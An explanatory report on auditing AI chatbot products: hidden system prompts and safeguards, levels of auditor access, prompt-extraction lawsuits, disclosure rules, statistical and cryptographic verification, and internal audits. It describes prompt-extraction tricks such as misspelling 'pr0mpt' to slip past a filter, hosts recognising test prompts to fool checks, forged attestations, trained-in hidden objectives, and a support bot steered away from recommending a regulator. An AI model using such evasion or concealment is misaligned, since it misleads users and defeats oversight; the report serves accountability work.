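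Access to activations on the live service would help a great deal. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues (2025) in which an agent identified the subject of fine-tuning much more accurately by comparing activations before and after the training than by asking questions. Without such access, the inspector needs proof from the server, such as an attestation of the software it is running.

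### Safety and the auditor's access

Even knowing exactly how a product will answer may not be enough to judge whether it is safe. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most safety questions can't be answered without specifying how and where people will use the model. Their main example is a phishing email, which can read like any other work email because the malicious part is the attachment or linked page, which the model has no access to. A model would therefore have to refuse to write any emails in order to reliably refuse to write phishing emails.

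They limit the claim mainly to misuse and accept a few exceptions, including child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They think the argument also applies, less strongly, to many accidents and biases. They propose putting most defences outside the model, for example by scanning emails and monitoring an account's whole history for misuse.

The argument also applies to some product layers. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't see the attachment either. Verification programmes for security professionals fit the essay better because they bring in facts from outside the conversation.

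One of its examples looks weaker now. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information about making pathogens is readily available online and that the laboratory work is the hard part. For the Mythos 5 card, six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in language models, spent 16 hours designing a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders estimated the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Six teams are a small sample, and the laboratory work remains hard, but this is far more help than a web search would give. So the damage misuse could do depends partly on the model, even if the model can't tell who is misusing it.

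*ai safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The mixed results of Fable's self-harm prompt support this view.

Auditors therefore need to know what kind of access they have. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of different answers. White-box access lets the auditor inspect weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access provides information about how the company built and deployed the system, including code, training data and internal test results.

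They argue that black-box audits are too weak for rigorous scrutiny, partly because an auditor can't study the input and output filters separately from the model. But they define white-box access as full access to "the system", which is ambiguous for a chatbot. An auditor with the main model's weights has white-box access to *f* but not to the assembly step *A* or the gate *G*. The system prompt would count as a deployment detail, so a company could grant white-box access to its model and still withhold the prompt.

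*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. Testing the live product has the great advantage of covering every layer at once, including ones the auditor doesn't know about. But the guarantee holds only if the auditor gets the same product as everyone else, and the differences between apps and APIs show how easily an auditor could test the wrong one. A company that knows the tests in advance could also adjust its answers to them, as Casper and colleagues warn.

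### Five cases compared

The table lists what each kind of access would reveal about four cases from real products and about a hidden objective like those in *AuditBench*. "Prompts" means the full system prompt in use at the time, and "logs" means the company's records of each request, including the context and any intervention. Most entries are inferences, since no outsider has seen the logs.

| Case | Weights | Prompts | Logs | Outside testing |
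|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | How readily the model follows such an instruction | The instruction itself | When the instruction took effect and which replies it reached | The strange replies, but not their cause |
| Fable 5's silent safeguard | Nothing about the safeguard | Any added text, but no adapter or steering vector | Which requests the safeguard changed, if the software recorded it | Perhaps weaker answers, after many tests on the right subject |
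| WhatsApp's notes to its support bot | How the model would treat such a note | Probably nothing, because the notes were in help articles | The note, in any conversation that retrieved it | Evasive answers, if the tester asked about something like a lost phone |
| Self-harm prompt fix | The original faults | The new rules, but not how well they work | How the app handled real conversations | A gap between the app and the API, after many long conversations |
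| Trained-in hidden objective | Sometimes the objective, with the right tools and contexts | Nothing, or only a name that triggers it | Odd answers with no instruction to explain them | Sometimes the objective, if the behaviour appears in ordinary chat |

Logs would have been the most useful source in the first three cases, but they contain users' private conversations, and they include only what the company chose to record. An auditor might not need many of them. In the WhatsApp case, one conversation about a lost phone would probably have been enough.

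## Arguments over secrecy, disclosure rules and ways to verify

Companies seldom let outsiders see even one conversation with its full context. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) lists the usual reasons for keeping system prompts confidential. Secrecy is supposed to make prompt injection harder, protect a company's methods, keep its guardrails consistent, and stop users from finding the safety rules and working around them.

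### Which layers need to be secret

The security argument for secrecy is that attackers who know the rules can exploit the gaps between them. This has some merit, since Anthropic's published prompt names six kinds of warning that its software may insert, and anyone who reads it knows which warnings to forge. But secrecy is weak protection, because an automated agent can get many models to describe their instructions in a single request, and telling a model not to reveal its prompt makes the extracted copies only slightly worse. A determined attacker can usually get a rough copy, so secrecy works best against the people who pose the least danger, such as users who wonder why a chatbot refused a request but probably won't try to extract its prompt.

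Anthropic has published chat prompts for more than two years, which suggests that it finds the drawbacks acceptable. This is only moderate evidence, because the company may be publishing just the parts that are safe to publish. It withholds the wording of the warnings and every version it uses with web search on.

The argument for secrecy is much stronger for classifiers. An attacker who had Fable 5's second-stage classifier and its threshold could test attacks on a private computer without limit, with no account to lose and no charge for blocked requests. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed only hours to find a first jailbreak on the live product, and a private search would presumably be faster. That is a good reason to withhold a classifier's parameters, but it hardly justifies hiding that the classifier exists, what subjects it covers, or that it has just acted on someone's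 request. This holds even though Anthropic expected the visible version of Fable 5's silent safeguard to catch more harmless requests.

The strength of the trade-secret argument depends on which company is making it. A company can spend months tuning a prompt that a competitor could copy in a second. Anthropic publishes much of its chat prompt anyway, with little risk, because its competitors don't have the model weights the prompt was written for. A small company that builds on somebody else's model has more to lose, because its prompts and retrieval system may be most of what it owns.

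None of these arguments justifies keeping an instruction secret merely because it is embarrassing. WhatsApp's rule against recommending a regulator had no obvious value to competitors and would have been of little use to an attacker.

### What 109 users wanted

Anna Neumann, who also led *Position is Power*, and her co-authors surveyed users about system prompts and analysed 109 responses. The participants probably knew more about AI than most people. About 44% used it at least daily, and only 12% had been fully unaware that system prompts exist. Everyone read an explanation with real examples from Anthropic and xAI before giving an opinion.

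About 68% definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts. Another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as when a chatbot gives legal, medical or financial advice, or when it refuses an innocent request. The other 11% wanted none.

When asked which general arguments against disclosure were valid, 72.5% of respondents accepted security risks, 57% accepted misuse, and 40% accepted that people might use published prompts for political attacks. Legal liability and brand protection persuaded them least. Since 89% wanted at least some transparency, many must have thought the security risk was real but worth taking.

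People most often wanted disclosure at first use (60%), after a system update (55%) and on demand in the settings (55%). The complete prompt was the most popular format (27%), followed by a summary (23%). People mostly wanted the full text when they went looking in the settings, but preferred a summary at the start of a new chat.

Participants who chose formats limited to certain topics most often picked compliance and response quality, at about 20% each. Only 7.6% of choices were for deployment and operation, the category that includes tools. Tools take up most of the words in leaked prompts, so a company could give users much of what they asked for without publishing its tool instructions. However, users can only ask for layers they know about. The survey was about system prompts, whereas WhatsApp's rule was in a help article.

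The 89% figure probably overstates how many people would read a prompt, because saying yes takes no effort and the survey had just told participants about hidden instructions. But only a much larger bias could turn the two thirds who definitely want transparency into a minority. Meeting the request for notice of updates would require a company to keep a dated record of changes as well as a page with the current text.

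Most participants wanted information about the prompt. About 79% also wanted some control over it, but only 8% wanted to edit it without restriction. Several doubted that they could predict what their edits would do.

### Extracted prompts in court

In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, for trying to extract its system prompt. In its complaint, OpenEvidence accused Pathway's co-founder, Louis Mullie, of repeated "cyberattacks" that consisted of typing requests into the chatbot. One message asked whether the antibiotic bacitracin is a beta lactam and then asked for the "pr0mpt", spelled with a zero, presumably to get past a filter. OpenEvidence sued for theft of trade secrets, computer fraud, breach of its terms of use, circumvention of copyright protection and unfair competition.

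Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) says the case centers on a single 15-minute chat. According to Pathway, the chatbot answered the challenged requests with variations on "This question is outside the scope of OpenEvidence." OpenEvidence had not alleged that Pathway obtained any part of the prompt, and had not shown the prompt to the court even under seal. Pathway added that some leading companies, such as Anthropic, publish their prompts. It also accused OpenEvidence's engineering lead of opening a Pathway account while posing as a physician.

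The legal question was whether asking a chatbot for its prompt counts as theft. Under US federal law, a trade secret must be valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means, and the owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. Proper means include reverse engineering, which is studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works, but not breaching a duty to keep something secret. According to JD Supra's summary of its motion, Pathway argued that prompting a public interface is reverse engineering. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide, treats the classification as unsettled.

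The nearest precedent may be *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), which Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* discusses in connection with copying a model's abilities. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The appeals court thought that collecting quotes by hand was unlikely ever to be improper, but that using a bot to collect an otherwise infeasible amount might well be. By that reasoning, extracting a prompt in a 15-minute chat looks fairly safe. An automated agent that extracts prompts from dozens of models is harder to judge, because it works at machine speed but takes only a few pages from each. It is also an open question whether breaking terms of use that forbid extraction turns reverse engineering into misappropriation.

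No court has answered these questions in OpenEvidence's cases. Doximity, another medical technology company, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway in October 2025 but kept the right to bring it again, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that about a week later OpenEvidence told a California court it had settled that similar case.

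That left a suit against Doximity, in which OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claim and relied on claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. In January 2026 Judge Richard Stearns let both sides' claims proceed, according to 何 (2026), in *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*. The companies settled in October, while still exchanging evidence. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, also reports the settlement.

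Trade-secret law therefore may not protect a company's prompt, but someone who extracts one could still be held liable. All three suits were between competitors, so they are an even weaker guide to how a court would treat a researcher or journalist who published a prompt to criticise it.

The law also gives companies a reason to hide prompts they might otherwise have left exposed. To keep the option of suing, a company has to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the prompt secret, and instructing the model to refuse requests for it is an easy one. Chambers expects that, if courts treat extraction as reverse engineering, some companies may strengthen their models' defences, which would also improve their claim to have a secret.

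### What the rules require, and who receives it

The American rules that deal most directly with prompts cover government purchasing. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A vendor can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights.

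That "or" lets a vendor with an awkward prompt disclose evaluations instead. A vendor could also disclose a bland prompt and leave any political slant in the model's weights, where much of the slant in DeepSeek's R1 lies.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turns the order into instructions for agencies. Every agency buying a language model must ask for four things:

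- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- user guides and similar resources
- a way for users to report bad outputs

System prompts are in a second, "enhanced" tier of disclosure, which an agency may request if it decides it needs more information. It can ask for prompts that guide the model's answers, particularly where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and for the types of output that filters restrict. It can also ask a reseller about any classifiers, prompts or fine-tuning the reseller has added. Requests should focus on matters directly relevant to truthfulness and neutrality, so an agency with a different concern, such as a router that sends its messages to a weaker model, would need another basis for asking.

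Even the basic tier can be useful when a developer is candid. An agency that bought Fable 5 on launch day would have been entitled to ask for its system card, the first version of which disclosed the silent safeguard. But agencies often buy through resellers, and the Office of Management and Budget acknowledges that how much resellers can provide depends on the developer's cooperation.

Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory department-wide rules in May. The memorandum's requirements don't apply to national security systems, and it lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

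The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) goes further on prompts. Companies sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, the developer of a model powerful enough to pose systemic risks gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report includes the system prompt and describes how the developer intends the model to behave, which topics it should refuse, and how it should rank conflicting instructions. xAI signed only this chapter, accepting the commitment about prompts but declining the chapters on transparency and copyright.

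The code's weakness is the timing of its reports. A developer has to update its report when something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, and periodically for its most capable models. A prompt edit like the one that had Grok discussing South Africa could be made and reversed between two updates.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, address catastrophic risks from frontier models. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. California also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify one, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Neither law requires developers to publish their system prompts. A safety framework might well describe a classifier that blocks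 questions about biological weapons, but neither law covers a rule against mentioning regulators.

| Rule | Product layers covered | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| US purchasing rules, basic tier | Whatever the system card describes | The agency buying the model |
| US purchasing rules, enhanced tier (optional) | Relevant prompts, types of filtered output, a reseller's own changes | The agency buying the model |
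| EU code, safety chapter | System prompt, intended behaviour, safeguards | The AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |
| California's SB 53 | Safeguards against catastrophic risk | The public, with redactions; the state, for incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safeguards against catastrophic risk | The public; the state, for incidents within 72 hours |

So when a disclosure rule covers the system prompt, an official sees the text but users don't. This answers most of the case for secrecy, since the prompt stays hidden from competitors and attackers. It does little for the people in Neumann's survey, who wanted to look up the instructions themselves. They would have to trust an official to notice a bad instruction and act on it.

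### Testing whether an API serves the stated model

An agency or regulator that receives a prompt still has only the company's word that the product uses it and runs the model the company names. Outsiders can test statistically whether the product runs that model if they have a trusted copy of its weights.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed such a check in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts to the company's API and to the trusted copy, several times each, and measures how similar the answers are:

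*D* = (average similarity among API answers) + (average similarity among trusted answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, two answers from different sets should be about as similar as two from the same set, and *D* should be close to zero. To judge whether *D* is too large to be chance, the tester pools the answers for each prompt, then repeatedly splits them into two random groups and recalculates *D*. If the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the API is serving something different.

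The test needed only a simple measure of similarity, based on how many positions in two answers match. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it had a median 77% chance of detecting the changes the researchers tried, such as compressing the weights to save money. The researchers then tested 31 commercial API endpoints that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released.

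A mismatch shows that something is different but not why. The host could have compressed the weights, added a system prompt, changed the randomness settings or introduced a bug. A match is reassuring only for the kinds of prompt in the test. A dishonest host could also recognise test prompts and answer them with the right model, or substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) finds that text-only tests are weak at detecting subtle or adaptive substitution.

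Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model to compare against, but they can compare an API's responses a few months apart, or the responses from two hosts. This can reveal an unannounced change, like the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found in an OpenAI model whose name hadn't changed, but the tester doesn't know which version the company had described.

### Finding a change that affects 0.03% of requests

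Tests of ordinary traffic are nearly useless against rare changes. For a change that affects 0.03% of requests, like Anthropic's silent safeguard, the earlier formula gives the number of random requests that a tester needs for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once:

0.9997ᴺ ≤ 0.05, so *N* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9997 ≈ 9,985

(A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the rate: 3 / 0.0003 = 10,000.)

Meeting the change is the easy part. Any model sometimes gives a bad answer, so to recognise the change, the tester has to show that answers are worse on average than those from an unaffected copy of the model. Suppose the unaffected copy solves 70% of a set of hard problems and the weakened one solves 50%. A standard formula gives the number of requests for each of the two groups:

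*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The factor 7.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If every request in the test triggers the safeguard, *p*₁ is 0.7, *p*₂ is 0.5, and *n* is about 90. If only 30% of requests trigger it, the success rate falls only from 70% to 64%, because the other requests are unaffected.

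| Share of the tester's requests affected | Requests for a 95% chance of meeting the change | Requests per group to show that answers are worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (random traffic) | 9,985 | About 915 million |
| 1% | 299 | About 825,000 |
| 30% | 9 | About 960 |
| 100% | 1 | About 90 |

Targeting helps so much because the number of requests needed falls with the square of the difference. If the tester can make the affected share a thousand times larger, the test needs about a millionth as many requests.

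Anthropic's system card named the affected subject, so researchers could have concentrated on questions about training large models. Without the card, a tester could list, for example, 100 suspicious subjects and test each one separately. Guarding against false alarms across 100 tests would raise the number of requests per subject from 90 to about 215, or 21,500 per group in all. That is far fewer than 915 million and feasible for a well-funded laboratory. The method fails if the right subject isn't on the list, or if the company applies the change only to certain accounts.

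The numbers also depend on having an unaffected copy to compare with. For Fable 5, that copy would have been Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use.

### Signed logs and proof from the server

Cryptography can replace some of this testing if the company cooperates. The simplest tool is a signed change log. Each time the company edits its prompt, it calculates a short fingerprint of the new text, signs the fingerprint and adds it to a public log where nobody can remove entries unnoticed. If the company also publishes the text, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint and that the company hasn't altered earlier entries.

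The company doesn't have to publish the text straight away. It can attach a long random number to the prompt before calculating the fingerprint, so that nobody can confirm a guess at the wording. Later, it can show the prompt and the number to a court or an auditor, who can check that this was the text logged on a given date. The log would therefore prevent even a company that insists on secrecy from passing off a cleaned-up prompt as the original after an incident.

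A log can't prove that the product used the logged prompt. xAI's employees copied Grok's prompts to GitHub by hand, and in July 2025 a code update made the bot on X use old instructions that weren't in the repository. Signing each entry would not have helped, because the authentic entries would still have omitted those instructions.

Attestation lets a user's device check that a server is running the software recorded in the public log. Manufacturers build a secret key into some processors. When the server starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with that key. The user's device can check the signature, compare the fingerprint with the log, and refuse to send anything if they don't match. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024 for AI requests too large for a phone, works broadly this way.

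For a chatbot, the fingerprint could cover the weights, the system prompt, the context-assembly code and the classifiers (*f*, *A* and *G* in the earlier notation). The software would also have to reject any prompt, adapter or steering vector outside the fingerprint, or an operator could add one after the check. Such a system would have exposed the July 2025 update to Grok as soon as the fingerprint changed.

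A fingerprint check would have missed WhatsApp's notes, because retrieved text changes with every question and can't be part of a fixed fingerprint. A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that the software is any good, so someone still has to read its code and prompt. If the software can pass a request to a second server, as a fallback does, the user needs proof from that server too.

Another problem is that attestation's designers mostly wanted to protect customers from hackers and dishonest staff, whereas here the company under suspicion has physical access to the servers. In the TEE.fail attack (2025), academic researchers attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the secret keys that sign attestations on recent Intel systems. A company could in principle do the same to its own servers and forge the proof. But a large developer would be taking a serious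 legal and commercial risk to hide a prompt, so attestation would still make cheating much less attractive.

### Auditors inside the company

An auditor with inside access can read the secret prompt, inspect the classifiers and ask staff why they made a change. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gave an example of what such access can add when it published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

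METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

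Monitoring is a product layer, so this is direct evidence that a company's published account of its layers can make readers too confident. Readers still can't see the examples and have to trust METR's reading of them. METR wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, so better tests are needed even with inside access.

Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitment is voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a standard to audit against. The companies will also choose their own auditors, a familiar problem in financial auditing.

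How much the auditors can establish about product layers will depend on their access. With only documents, they could establish about as much as a government agency that has received a system card. If they had the live configuration and the request logs, they could find a safeguard like Fable 5's without sending 10,000 test messages. They could also search the logs for every request on which the software had applied an adapter or a steering vector, if the company had recorded this.
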